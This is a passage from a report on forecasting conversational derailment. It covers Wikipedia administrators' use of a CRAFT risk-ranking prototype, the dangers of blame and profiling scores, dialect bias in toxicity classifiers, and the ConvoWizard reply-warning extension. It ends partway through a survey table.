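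Fine-tuning on real conversations, as Kim's team did, may not remove these distortions. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including the Llama model that Kim's team used, on replies from Reddit and two other platforms. Toxicity was among the features that best distinguished simulated replies from human ones, even after the researchers tried to make the simulated replies more realistic. Fine-tuning made some models' replies easier to distinguish from human ones. However, the models in this study imitated particular users and had less of the conversation to work from than Kim's simulator does.

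The comparison with random deferral shows that the simulated replies are useful on average. They could still be much less accurate for some subjects or groups of users, and nobody has tested for this. For example, if the simulator wrote calm replies to hostile comments about one religion and angry replies to the same comments about another, the system would hold back more alerts about the first religion, and its members would get less protection.

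A site could check by logging every alert the system holds back. Since nobody intervenes in those cases, the rest of the conversation shows whether holding back was right. The site could then compare across subjects and communities how often these conversations ended in attacks.

### What a missed attack costs

Fewer false alarms mainly benefit moderators, who have less to read, and people in civil conversations, who get fewer needless interruptions. Lower recall harms the people who are attacked in conversations the forecaster fails to flag.

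Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, give some idea of the harm a toxic comment may do. They analyzed 57 million comments on editors' personal talk pages in six languages. On English Wikipedia, editors who received a toxic comment were active on about 1.2 fewer days over the next 100 days than expected from the change among similar editors who received an ordinary comment. New editors were especially vulnerable, and those who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue. Smirnov and colleagues caution that a wider conflict might cause both the comment and the loss of activity, so these figures may overstate the comment's effect.

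A missed alert does harm only if somebody would have used it to prevent the attack. On a site where 1% of conversations derail, deferral avoids nearly 100 false alerts for each extra attack it misses. If moderators could prevent one in five of the attacks they were warned about (an invented figure), deferral would avoid almost 500 false alerts for each preventable attack it missed. Deferral may well be worthwhile if every alert interrupts a conversation. It looks less worthwhile if an alert only moves a thread up a moderator's reading list, because a false alert then takes a minute or two to check, while a missed attack may drive an editor off the site.

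### Who should set the parameter

The setting of τ decides how this trade is made. The table gives the results on ChangeMyView, in percentages.

| τ | The system holds an alert if | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 2 of 10 replies are calm | 67.2 | 16.8 | 51.3 |
| 5 | at least 6 are calm | 70.0 | 23.3 | 63.2 |
| 7 | at least 8 are calm | 70.9 | 26.7 | 68.4 |
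| 9 | all 10 are calm | 71.2 | 31.5 | 73.9 |
| 10 | never | 70.9 | 34.3 | 76.1 |

Accuracy hardly changes between τ = 7 and τ = 10, so it gives little reason to prefer one setting in that range over another. The choice depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless alert, and a developer has no special authority to decide that for a community. Kim and colleagues describe τ as a control for end users. They call for user studies before anyone deploys such a system, partly because needless interventions could suppress minority views.

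Wikipedia already has a comparable arrangement for Automoderator, a tool that reverts edits a model scores as likely vandalism. According to Lo and Walton (2024), in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development*, each language edition has to request the tool, and that edition's administrators control the settings and can switch it off. Editors could compare the tool's decisions with their own before it went live, and a dashboard shows its estimated false positive rate.

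In Wikimedia Phabricator's planning discussion *How will communities configure Automoderator?*, participants worried that a drastic change to the threshold could make the tool useless or far too aggressive. They suggested letting only administrators change it, keeping a public history of changes and offering a few preset levels. Phabricator's *Define Automoderator's default configuration for small wikis* proposes a cautious starting threshold of 0.985.

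Presets would suit τ well because it has only a few useful values, and a site could publish the error rates for each. But a dashboard would need to show missed attacks as well as false alarms. If it showed only false alarms, lowering τ would always look like an improvement, even down to the setting where the system misses nearly half of all attacks.

Administrators also shouldn't choose the setting alone, because fewer alerts save them time while other people suffer most of the attacks. Asking the community for comments may not be enough. Lo and Walton acknowledge that the people who answer such requests are self-selected and may not be representative. A newcomer who left after being insulted won't be among them, so a site would have to seek out people who have been attacked and ask them.

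## A tool that ranks at-risk threads for Wikipedia administrators

Schluger and colleagues studied how a forecaster could help Wikipedia's administrators, the volunteers who can block users and delete pages. They interviewed nine administrators and had them try a prototype that ranks live discussions by risk score. Five of the nine said the ranking would help them find threads to watch, but one warned against letting an algorithm decide what to do about them. No larger trial seems to have followed, and there is no sign that Wikipedia has adopted such a tool.

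### The interviews

Each interview took about an hour on Zoom. The first half covered how the administrator dealt with tense discussions, and the second covered the prototype. All nine administrators moderated talk page discussions, which only some administrators choose to do. Wikipedia has no separate title for these people, and Schluger and colleagues found them by asking each participant to recommend others. They acknowledge that this may have reached only one branch of the administrators' social network.

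The interviewers first showed each administrator a conversation without its risk scores. They asked how likely it was to turn uncivil and whether the administrator would want to watch it. Then they revealed the scores and asked the same questions again. This order let the administrators form a view before the scores could influence it.

The interview script also includes questions about how certain a prediction would need to be before an administrator would watch a thread or step in. It offers three levels, at which 20%, 50% or 80% of the flagged conversations would derail. Unfortunately, Schluger and colleagues don't report the answers. Even the lowest level is optimistic, because with its error rates from the Wikipedia test, CRAFT would reach 20% precision only on pages where about one conversation in eight derailed.

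### The ranked list and the comment scores

The prototype was a website that followed eight talk pages. The researchers picked pages where they expected conflict, including those on Donald Trump, Kim Jong-un, global warming and the COVID-19 pandemic. Wikipedia's software treats a talk page like any other page and doesn't track separate conversations, so the prototype compared successive versions of each page and used rules of thumb to work out which changes were new comments and which thread each belonged to. At regular intervals, it ran CRAFT on the updated threads.

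The main screen listed the threads from highest to lowest risk score, with darker shades of red for higher scores. Wikipedia's moderators already use lists like this. Huggle, a popular program for fighting vandalism, sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism.

Unlike an alert, a thread's position in the list changed with its latest score, and an arrow beside the thread showed how much the latest comment had changed that score. In the five-comment example from the start of this report, the third comment raises the score from 0.35 to 0.61, so the thread would move up the list with a large upward arrow. After the fifth comment, the score would be back down to 0.30, and the thread would have a smaller downward arrow.

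In one snapshot of 78 threads, a thread about how to write Korean names in the Latin alphabet had the highest score, 0.776. Only one other thread scored above 0.55, the threshold that ConvoWizard uses. A ranked list doesn't need a threshold, because an administrator can start at the top and read for as long as time allows. But a brief lull can move a thread down the list just before an attack, as would have happened in the ChangeMyView thread about religion.

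Clicking on a thread opened the whole conversation, with the author, time and risk score beside each comment. An administrator could see where the score had jumped but not why it had.

### What administrators already do early

The administrators valued civil discussion as a means to good articles and a good environment for editors. Rudeness threatens both because it drives people away and distracts them from the work.

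Several administrators already stepped in before anyone had broken a rule. One joined tense discussions as an ordinary participant and brought them back to their subject, which took knowledge of the topic and continued attention. Another would leave a single polite comment that addressed each person's concerns, which also required understanding the dispute but not staying in the discussion. A third posted notices asking people to remain civil and to discuss the content instead of one another. The same notice can go on any page, so this method would be the easiest to use more widely if a forecaster found the threads.

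Some evidence from Reddit suggests that reminders work. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites Matias's study of r/science, a forum for discussing research, in which a pinned comment stating the rules raised compliance among first-time commenters by about 8.4 percentage points and newcomers' participation by about 70%. But newcomers may break rules because they don't know them, and a reminder may have less effect on experienced Wikipedia editors in the middle of an argument, who usually do.

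### When a valued editor is rude

After an attack, administrators can impose a sanction such as a block, but they hesitate when the attacker writes a lot of good articles. One described the difficulty of holding experienced editors to account without losing them. Another called the effort to rein in one influential but uncivil editor "excruciating". If administrators do nothing, though, the people being insulted could leave.

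If an administrator prevents the attack by speaking up early, they never face this choice. Speaking up early also suits people who don't enjoy policing others. One of the nine said they hadn't become an administrator in order to block people.

However, early intervention could worsen an existing unfairness. One administrator thought the community was already far too willing to forgive rudeness from its experienced members. That complaint would be even more justified if administrators spoke privately to valued editors before a conversation turned uncivil but only blocked everyone else afterward. They would need to offer the same early help to newcomers, whom they are less likely to know.

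### When help looks like a threat

One administrator had become much less willing to step in early after finding that it didn't work very well. When an uninvolved administrator appears in a dispute, editors assume a sanction is coming, and even a friendly reminder can sound like a warning. This administrator found public attempts to calm people down particularly ineffective, and might instead privately message someone they knew.

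The administrator who leaves single neutral comments had a better experience. They thought an outsider, especially an administrator, could usually get a conversation back on topic. Both could be right, since an administrator's authority might reassure some editors and alarm others. Nine interviews are too few to show which reaction is more common.

The answer matters more with a forecaster, because it would send administrators to many threads that would stay civil anyway. Suppose administrators commented in 1,000 threads that CRAFT had flagged, on pages where 5% of conversations derail. Without the comments, about 84 of those threads would end in an attack and 916 would stay civil. If the comments prevented one attack in five (an invented figure), they would prevent about 17. But if they also provoked an attack in 2% of the civil threads, they would cause about 18, slightly more than they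 prevented.

An administrator who reads each thread first and comments only where it seems likely to help should do better than this, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Finding threads to watch

All nine administrators liked the idea of monitoring conversations likely to derail, so they could step in at a good moment or respond quickly to an attack. Monitoring them by hand was impractical. One administrator knew of 60 or 65 ongoing discussions that would always be at risk, and usually waited for someone to ask for help or came across trouble by chance. Another sometimes left a browser tab open on a worrying discussion, because Wikipedia's software offered no easy way to get updates.

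The administrators differed in how well they thought they could predict derailment themselves. Four were confident they could do it anywhere on Wikipedia. Another four thought they could do it only in specific contexts, and without much confidence. The ninth thought they could do it only for a handful of topics and for people they knew personally.

Five of the nine judged by what people wrote and how they wrote it. The other four used only background information, such as the topic, the number of participants, and the editors' experience or usernames. The 2018 Wikipedia study suggests that experience is a poor predictor, but it paired conversations from the same talk page, so it did not test whether the topic is useful.

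One administrator's example of a bad start was an editor asking, "Hey, why did you undo my edit?" The 2018 study linked direct questions like this to later attacks.

The prototype seemed most useful for finding threads. One administrator would pick those with the highest scores. Another liked the arrows, and would inspect a thread if its score was rising but probably not if it was falling.

Three administrators wanted to see the age of each conversation. CRAFT's score changes only when somebody posts, so a heated thread keeps its high score after everyone has left. The prototype already left out most inactive threads, but nothing on the screen made this clear. Five administrators wanted information about the participants, which could lead to profiling.

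Three also asked for a summary of how the conversation was ending. Arguments often drift from the subject in the title, and an administrator can't write a helpful comment without knowing what people are now arguing about. Language models could write such summaries, but perhaps not yet well enough. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes interviews in which 14 Wikipedians read a discussion, summarized it and then reviewed an AI summary. They said the AI summaries often missed elements specific to the Wikipedia community.

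### Agreement and disagreement with the scores

Overall, the administrators said that the scores beside individual comments matched their own first impressions. This suggests that they would find the display easy to understand, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts were right. If an administrator's impression and the score both depend on angry wording, they will match even if the thread later calms down. Schluger and colleagues chose the conversations, and they don't report how those conversations ended or how often the scores and the administrators agreed. The administrators may also have been generous about the tool because they were talking to its developers.

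Administrators disagreed with the tool most notably about conversations they expected to stop. One saw a high score after the last comment but thought the user would probably "rage quit" instead of posting an insult. If that happened, the high score would count as a false positive, but Wikipedia might still lose an editor, which administrators also want to prevent.

Schluger and colleagues suggest that a later version could forecast outcomes other than attacks. Kim and colleagues mention that researchers have already tried to forecast disengagement. A separate score for quitting would be useful because the best response may differ from the best response to a likely attack. A message of support might help an editor who is about to give up, while a public reminder to be civil could push them to quit.

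### Why a person should make the decision

One administrator said they would trust a browser plug-in that highlighted a heated discussion and suggested taking a look. They would be less inclined to trust one that told them to block somebody, and they didn't think an algorithm could be trusted to decide on its own.

CRAFT's error rates support this view, since a program that posted a warning in every flagged thread would annoy people in many civil ones. People can also use information that CRAFT doesn't have, such as whether the editors have quarreled before or have just settled the matter on another page. A risk score doesn't show which response would work, so someone still has to decide whether to join the discussion, leave a comment, write to a participant privately or stay away.

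An administrator who simply goes along with the score is not much of a safeguard. In the interviews, administrators judged a conversation before they saw its scores. With the ranked list, they would know that a thread was rated high-risk before reading it, and might then see hostility in an innocent question. Schluger and colleagues want researchers to study how a forecaster's errors influence moderators. One possible precaution is to mix a few low-risk threads into the list and hide all the scores until the administrator has read the thread. This would also show how often administrators see trouble where the forecaster doesn't.

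The researchers put the prototype behind a password to prevent misuse, and displayed the comment scores to give administrators some insight into the ranking. Before anyone deploys such a tool, they recommend:

- analyzing what kinds of errors the forecaster makes
- teaching moderators about its limitations and ethical risks, and making its suggestions easier to understand
- adding design features that discourage misuse
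- running a larger study over a longer period and on a broad selection of discussions, possibly in a sandbox (a test environment separate from the live site).

Training moderators about the tool's errors would have to cover the base rate, the share of all threads that derail. Even if that share were 5%, only about one in twelve flagged threads would derail. An administrator who knew only CRAFT's test accuracy might expect most of the threads near the top of the list to derail.

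### What has happened since 2022

The larger study doesn't seem to have taken place. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues, including one of the 2022 researchers, were still calling for careful user studies before deployment. They describe the 2022 work as an academic user study, in contrast to products in real use, such as Nextdoor's. The publication list of Chang, another of the 2022 researchers, includes no later study of administrators. Wikimedia's *Research:Projects* directory, which has entries up to 2025, includes no project whose title suggests a forecasting tool for administrators.

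The same group did plan a trial on Wikipedia, but with editors. Cornell University's *Research:ConvoWizard* describes a study in which editors would use the browser extension for at least two months and answer surveys before and after. Recruitment was due to begin in June 2023, but in July 2024 the results section still read "TBD". Research on GitHub has the same gap, and in December 2025 Imran and colleagues called for studies of how forecasting models and human moderators affect one another.

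*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of administrators on six language editions of Wikipedia in late 2024. Of those who answered, 76.5% had occasional or frequent conflict with editors, and 49.9% wanted more support in conflict. These figures are about disputes involving the administrators themselves, so they don't show that administrators want forecasts of other people's arguments.

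The survey team also found that English Wikipedia had lost more active administrators since 2018 than any of the other 20 large editions they examined. A good ranking could help the remaining administrators use their time better, but many false alarms would add to their work.

A ranked list would fit the Wikimedia Foundation's plans for AI. According to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, its priorities include AI that assists moderators and more time for human judgment and discussion. Support from editors is less certain. In 2015, a volunteer used Wikimedia Phabricator to propose a tool that would flag abuse on talk pages in real time. The proposal received six votes of support and ranked 83rd out of 107.

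### What nine interviews can support

Nine interviews are enough to show that some administrators already intervene early, and that at least one has found it can backfire. Through the interviews, the researchers also learned of problems they would have struggled to find in test data, such as users who quit instead of attacking.

Nine administrators are too few to estimate how common any of these views are. English Wikipedia had 838 administrators in October 2024. Five of the nine found the scores and arrows useful, but even if they had all been chosen at random, the share of all administrators who agree could be from about 21% to 86%. A random sample of nine would also have a 39% chance of missing an objection shared by one administrator in ten. Recruiting by referral makes missing such an objection more likely, because people who know one another may have similar views. Asikin-Garmager and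 colleagues avoided that problem by choosing current administrators at random from survey respondents who had volunteered, although they interviewed only five.

The interviews also can't show whether the tool would prevent attacks. A study could test this by showing administrators a random half of the high-risk threads, leaving the other half off their list, and comparing how many in each group ended in an attack. If 8.4% of the hidden threads ended in an attack and administrators prevented one in five attacks in the threads they saw, the study would need about 3,900 threads in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The prototype's snapshot contained 78 threads, so a study of this size would need many more talk pages or a very long time.

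## Blaming and profiling participants

Several administrators who tried the Wikipedia prototype wanted it to identify the comment that would trigger a derailment, and one thought it could show how each user's comments usually score. Schluger and colleagues advise against both features. A forecaster doesn't model causes, so it can't tell a person who provokes an attack from the person they provoke. Showing a user's average score would let the forecaster's errors affect that user's reputation, and those errors may well most affect groups that moderation software already misjudges.

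### Civil POV pushing

The administrators wanted to know about causes so they could be fair. One administrator reads the whole discussion before acting, since it wouldn't be right to speak to only one user if somebody else was goading them.

The hardest cases involve what Wikipedia editors call civil POV ("point of view") pushing, in which someone stays polite while trying to make an article reflect their own opinion. They "keep bugging people", as one administrator put it, until everyone else is tired of arguing. If another editor loses their temper, that editor's comment is the only one that breaks a rule. The administrator thought a harsh sanction might be inappropriate in that situation. Elsewhere online, people call a similar tactic sealioning, in which someone keeps politely asking for evidence, often after others have provided it.

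One conversation is rarely enough to identify a civil POV pusher, because good Wikipedia editors also ask for sources. The first editor in the Belgian thread keeps asking for a source, and may have a reasonable, unanswered question or may be continuing a campaign from other threads. An editor with an unpopular but well-sourced view may have to repeat it many times, and opponents could dismiss this as pushing. According to Schluger and colleagues, Wikipedia acknowledges that identifying these users is one of the hardest and most patience-testing tasks for its moderators.

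### A risk score that rises at the wrong comment

Suppose Ana wants the article on a spa town to state that its water cures arthritis. Other editors have rejected her source in several earlier threads. She starts another thread, and Ben replies. The table shows an invented risk score after each comment.

| Comment | Writer | What the comment does | Risk score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Thanks Ben for his patience and asks why the article can't mention the cure | 0.24 | |
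| 2 | Ben | Links to the thread where editors rejected her source | 0.29 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Ana | Thanks him and asks him to go through the reasons once more | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| 4 | Ben | Points out that she has asked nine times and asks if she ever reads the answers | 0.68 | +0.41 |

Ben's fourth comment reads, "You have asked this nine times. Do you ever read the answers?" It starts with "you" and contains a direct question, two of the cues that the 2018 study linked to later attacks. These cues justify raising the forecaster's score, and if Ben insults Ana in his next comment, the alert will count as a correct forecast.

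However, a tool that blamed whoever wrote the comment that raised the risk score most would blame Ben. Ana's politeness even lowers the score slightly at comment 3. The tool would work worst in the cases where administrators most wanted it, because a civil POV pusher avoids the kind of wording that raises the score.

A forecaster that used the earlier threads might give a high score from the first comment. Its forecasts would be better, but the high score still wouldn't show who was at fault. It might reflect Ana's persistence, Ben's short temper or just their past quarrels.

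### Prediction and cause

The change in the score at comment *t* is

*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − 1).

It measures how much the forecaster's estimate changed when it read the comment. The causal effect of the comment is a different quantity. It compares what would happen if someone posted comment *c* with what would happen if they posted some alternative, *c*′, at the same point in the same conversation:

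P(attack | do(*c*)) − P(attack | do(*c*′)).

The "do" means that someone sets the wording from outside and leaves everything else as it was, including the participants' moods. The answer also depends on what replaces Ben's comment, since a patient explanation might have a different effect from silence.

Blunt questions can predict attacks without causing them. For example, in 200 of 1,000 hypothetical threads, a long dispute has already exhausted one of the editors. Exhausted editors ask more blunt questions and make more attacks, but the questions themselves have no effect on whether an attack follows.

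| | Threads | Attacks | Share with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted editor, blunt question | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Exhausted editor, no blunt question | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| No exhausted editor, blunt question | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| No exhausted editor, no blunt question | 720 | 18 | 2.5% |

Attacks occur in 50 of the 240 threads with a blunt question (21%) and in 30 of the 760 without one (4%). A forecaster that uses only the wording should therefore give a much higher score after a blunt question. But rewording every blunt question would not prevent any attacks, because exhaustion causes both the questions and the attacks.

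A randomized experiment of the kind Zhang and colleagues suggest could test for a causal effect. A site could randomly pick half of the users who are about to post a blunt question and suggest that they reword it. If fewer of their threads ended in an attack than the other users' threads, the suggestion would have caused the difference. To study civil POV pushing, administrators could ask users in a random half of suitable threads to stop repeating a question that others have answered.

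Such experiments would estimate average effects over many threads. They couldn't establish that Ben's comment caused the insult in his thread, because nobody can rerun that thread with a different comment.

A language model could simulate a second run by replacing Ben's comment with a patient answer and writing possible continuations. But these would only be the model's predictions, and they wouldn't establish what Ana and Ben would have done. Deleting a comment and recalculating the risk score has the same limitation, since it shows only how much the forecast depends on that comment.

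Even good evidence about what caused the insult wouldn't settle who was to blame. If it would not have happened without both Ana's ninth request and Ben's temper, both are causes. Deciding how much to blame each of them requires a judgment about what the community expects of its members.

Software could still help with the reading. The warning by Schluger and colleagues dates from 2022, and language models have since become much better at searching long records. A model could find and link to the eight earlier threads in which Ana asked her question. An administrator could then check the links and decide whether she had ever received a proper answer. The links would be more useful than a blame score and much easier to correct.

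### How scores become a reputation

The administrator who suggested a summary of each user's usual scores called it "Big Brother territory". In the invented thread, Ana's two comments average 0.26 and Ben's average 0.49, so after enough such threads Ben would have the worse record.

Each score reflects the whole conversation so far, not an individual user's behavior. Suppose an administrator joins after Ben's outburst with a calming remark, and the score falls from 0.68 to 0.60. The remark has helped, but it still has the second-highest score in the thread. Someone who often mediates heated discussions would end up with a bad average. A profile based on changes in the score would treat the mediator more fairly, but it would also credit Ana for her politeness and blame Ben.

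Active users would also collect false alerts. At the 34% false positive rate that Gemma2 had on ChangeMyView, someone who took part in 20 conversations that all stayed civil would have about seven alerts on their record.

One might hope that errors would cancel out over many comments. Random errors do, but systematic ones don't. If *m* is the average score a user's comments deserve, *b* is the model's bias against the user's dialect and *s* is the typical random error in a single score, then the average over *n* comments is roughly

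*m* + *b* ± *s*/√*n*.

As the number of comments *n* grows, the random error in a user's average score shrinks but the bias *b* does not. For example, two equally civil users might both deserve an average of 0.20, but the model scores one user's dialect 0.05 too high, and the typical random error per comment is 0.20. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the dialect speaker looks worse about 57% of the time when we compare one comment from each user, slightly more than chance, and about 96% of the time when we compare averages over 100 comments from each. A bias too small to notice in any one comment therefore becomes a consistent difference in reputation, and more data makes the ranking look more reliable without making it fairer.

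A bad reputation can also lead moderators to record more violations by a user, which then seem to confirm the reputation. Suppose two users each break a rule in 5 of every 100 comments, but moderators check 80% of the comments by the user with the bad reputation and 40% of the other's. Per 100 comments, they will record an average of four violations by the first user and two by the second, although the users behave identically. A forecaster trained on those records may learn to treat the first user's way of writing as a warning sign.

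### Measured bias in toxicity classifiers

Researchers have documented uneven errors most thoroughly in toxicity classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019), an influential early study, examined African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). Part of the problem lay in the human labels, as annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Another 2019 study found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

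*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the problem persisted in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. The model's average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard American English. But another model had guessed the dialects, and nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, so differences in content may explain part of the gap.

Error rates can also differ widely between dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter's tendency to block harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English, while the gaps for Indian English were close to zero. A comparison with misspelled prompts suggested that the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar text.

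Moderation filters can also be biased against a group because of how they treat individual words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on terms such as "black" to identify hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that opposed hate speech and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that avoided obvious slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people, so the same group can have harmless posts filtered out and still get less protection from abuse.

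Slurs that a community has reclaimed, meaning that its members use them with pride or affection, are a particularly difficult case. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that community members had labeled. The systems' agreement with those labels was between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored at or below chance. The community members had assumed that each post's author belonged to the group in question, which the text may not reveal.

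Chance and Chang also tried adding explanations of reclaimed language to the prompts. This raised the F1 of one system, Google's ShieldGemma, from 0.45 to 0.64. But it lowered the scores of derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so more real abuse might get through. Sabadin and colleagues make the same point about dialects, arguing that a system that is less sensitive to a dialect will silence fewer of its speakers but also protect them less.

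Newer models may do better. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, compared models with 1,854 people on simulated posts that varied in their slurs and their authors' demographics. The larger models came close to human judgment, but demographic bias remained, particularly in smaller models, and the published forecasters mostly use small models. Systems also disagree with one another, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, so a user's reputation could change just because a site switched models.

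### Are forecasters biased too?

A brief search found no published audit of a derailment forecaster for bias against a dialect or social group. Schluger and colleagues noted in 2022 that forecasters had received much less scrutiny than toxicity classifiers. The audits above don't give error rates for CRAFT or Gemma2, but they give several reasons to expect similar problems.

The most relevant evidence may come from software that detects emotions, because a forecaster's score largely reflects the tension already in a conversation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 875 tweets. For tweets with many features of African American English, the researchers relied on the judgments of three African American speakers of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on general American English and 60% on African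 American English.

Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool," which white readers may take as an insult but which is often banter in African American communities. The phrase also starts with a second-person pronoun, so the 2018 Wikipedia model would count it as a warning sign.

Bias could also enter through the Wikipedia dataset, because researchers used Perspective to select the civil conversations. If Perspective gave harmless comments in some dialect toxicity scores that were too high, ordinary conversations in that dialect would be missing from the civil examples. A forecaster would have little chance to learn that the dialect's usual phrasing is harmless. The crowdworkers' later checks couldn't restore the missing conversations.

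On ChangeMyView, the labels depend on what moderators choose to remove. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 online comments to simulate moderation teams with different demographics. They measured how much each team would reduce the toxicity that each demographic group perceived. A team matched to the gender, age and education of Reddit moderators reduced it by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. A team that resembled the US population reduced it by 14.9% and 17.5%, respectively. Black respondents had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups with every realistic team, between 10.6% and 13.5%.

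These simulations are not estimates for ChangeMyView, but they suggest how a forecaster could learn one group's standards. If moderators leave up a comment that many Black users would consider an attack, the conversation is labeled civil in the training data. The forecaster then learns not to warn about similar conversations, and the attacker's profile doesn't record the attack. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that forecasters may encode one community's idea of "tension" and misjudge acceptable disagreement elsewhere.

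Researchers could audit a model for dialect bias by collecting civil conversations in two dialects, having speakers of each dialect confirm the labels, and comparing false positive rates. To detect a difference between rates of 34% and 44% with 80% probability, they would need about 370 civil conversations per dialect. At the much stricter thresholds a live site would need, detecting a difference between 0.8% and 1.6% would take about 2,900 per dialect. They would also have to compare recall, or they could miss a group whose members receive fewer warnings before an attack. Wikipedia and ChangeMyView may not have enough conversations in certain dialects, so some data would probably have to come from other sites.

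### When a user's history is useful

Moderators have good reasons to look at users' past behavior. Some people cause trouble repeatedly, and a warning that suits a first offense may be pointless after the tenth. A civil POV pusher is almost impossible to recognize without reading earlier threads. If administrators ignored all history, Ana could start afresh every week, and Ben would always look like the aggressor.

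*Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) used people's early posts to predict which of them would later be banned. This is consistent with the chance-level result for participant features on Wikipedia, because those features were edit counts and anonymity, not what people had written.

Predicting bans has the same base rate problem as predicting attacks, though. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 newcomers will eventually be banned, and that a model flags 80% of them but also 20% of the others (all invented figures). It would flag 24 future offenders and 194 people who would never be banned, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. Moderators also decide whom to ban, so a model that predicts bans will partly learn their tendencies, including any unfair ones.

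Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that trolling doesn't come only from a fixed group of bad users. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues found that ordinary users may troll when they are in a bad mood and the discussion around them is already hostile. Both findings can be true, since some users offend repeatedly and others do so on a bad day or in a bad thread. A long-term average counts the second group's outbursts as evidence about their character, although a change in the discussion might have prevented them.

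A record of actual conduct is therefore a better basis for judging someone than a history of risk scores. If an administrator links to an insult that Ben posted last month, Ben can explain what led up to it, apologize, or point out that someone has quoted him out of context. He can't do this with an average risk score of 0.49, because it doesn't identify a particular comment. The 2017 finding is also a reason to let old incidents count for less over time, especially when a user has since been in other heated discussions without attacking anyone.

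## Warnings shown to the people in the conversation

A forecaster can also warn people who are about to reply, so that they can change what they write without anyone reporting or judging them. ConvoWizard, the browser extension for ChangeMyView, does this. In a small trial, participants spent about 9% longer on their replies in tense threads when the warnings were on, and most of them found the tool useful. The trial didn't measure whether fewer conversations ended in attacks. Nextdoor introduced a similar reminder in 2022, but its annual reports for 2022 and 2023 include no results for it.

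### A thread warning and feedback on the draft

ConvoWizard starts when a user clicks "reply". It reads the conversation from the web page and sends it to a server, where CRAFT calculates the risk score. If the score is above 0.55, a box in the reply form turns red and warns that the conversation is tense and might become uncivil. Otherwise, the box shows a neutral message. The red is deeper for higher scores.

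A second box gives feedback on the draft. Every five seconds, the extension sends the unfinished reply to the server, which scores the conversation as if the user had already posted it. If *r* is the thread's own risk score and *r*(draft) is the score with the draft added, the box shows:

- a red warning that the reply might increase tension, if *r*(draft) > *r*
- a green message that it might decrease tension, if *r*(draft) < *r* and *r* > 0.55
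- a neutral message otherwise.

The software ignores very small differences. The green message appears only in tense threads because early testers found it confusing to read that they had reduced tension when there was none.

In this invented example, a user replies in a thread with a risk score of 0.62:

| Draft | Risk score | Draft feedback |
|---|---|---|
| "You clearly didn't read the study." | 0.71 | red |
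| "The study covers only two cities." | 0.62 | neutral |
| "I may have missed it. Which part covers other cities?" | 0.54 | green |

ConvoWizard shows users a color rather than CRAFT's score, so they can't mistake 0.62 for a 62% chance of an attack, but they can still misread the color. A change in the score measures how much the draft changed CRAFT's forecast, which may differ from how the reply would affect its reader.

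CRAFT also estimates whether the comment after the draft will be an attack, not whether the draft is one. It was trained on conversations with the final attack cut off, so it had few examples of what follows an open insult. This may explain why one participant, who deliberately tested the tool, found that direct insults didn't always trigger a warning.

### Who took part

Chang and colleagues recruited participants through an announcement on ChangeMyView and direct messages to active members. In the first phase, 47 people used the full tool for 30 days and completed a survey, for which they received a $20 gift card. Of these, 33 said they would like to continue, and 14 finished a 60-day experiment for another $70.

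In the experiment, when a participant first clicked "reply" on a ChangeMyView post, the software randomly switched the feedback on or off for that post. Every participant therefore had the feedback some of the time. The researchers thought it would be infeasible to ask a separate control group to install an extension that did nothing.

They then matched each reply written with the feedback on to one the same person wrote with it off, in a thread with a similar risk score. They discarded replies that had no match, which left 334 pairs. The pairing keeps a few quick or unusually polite writers from distorting the result. But some pairs include replies from the first phase, when the feedback was always on, so the comparison isn't completely random.

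These volunteers probably cared more about civility than most users. They had been active on ChangeMyView for three years on average, and they had to use an old desktop version of Reddit because the extension didn't work on phones or the newer site. Chang and colleagues don't report how many people started the first phase and dropped out, and anyone annoyed by the warnings would have had a good reason to quit.

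### What the participants said

All 47 participants said they could tell, at least sometimes, when a discussion was at risk of turning uncivil, but 32 had posted a comment on ChangeMyView that they later regretted as offensive or uncivil. A warning might help such people by pointing out tension they had missed or by making them stop and think.

The survey asked about the two boxes separately. Some questions went only to people who remembered seeing the box change, so the totals differ.

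| Answer | Thread warning | Draft feedback |
|---|---|---|
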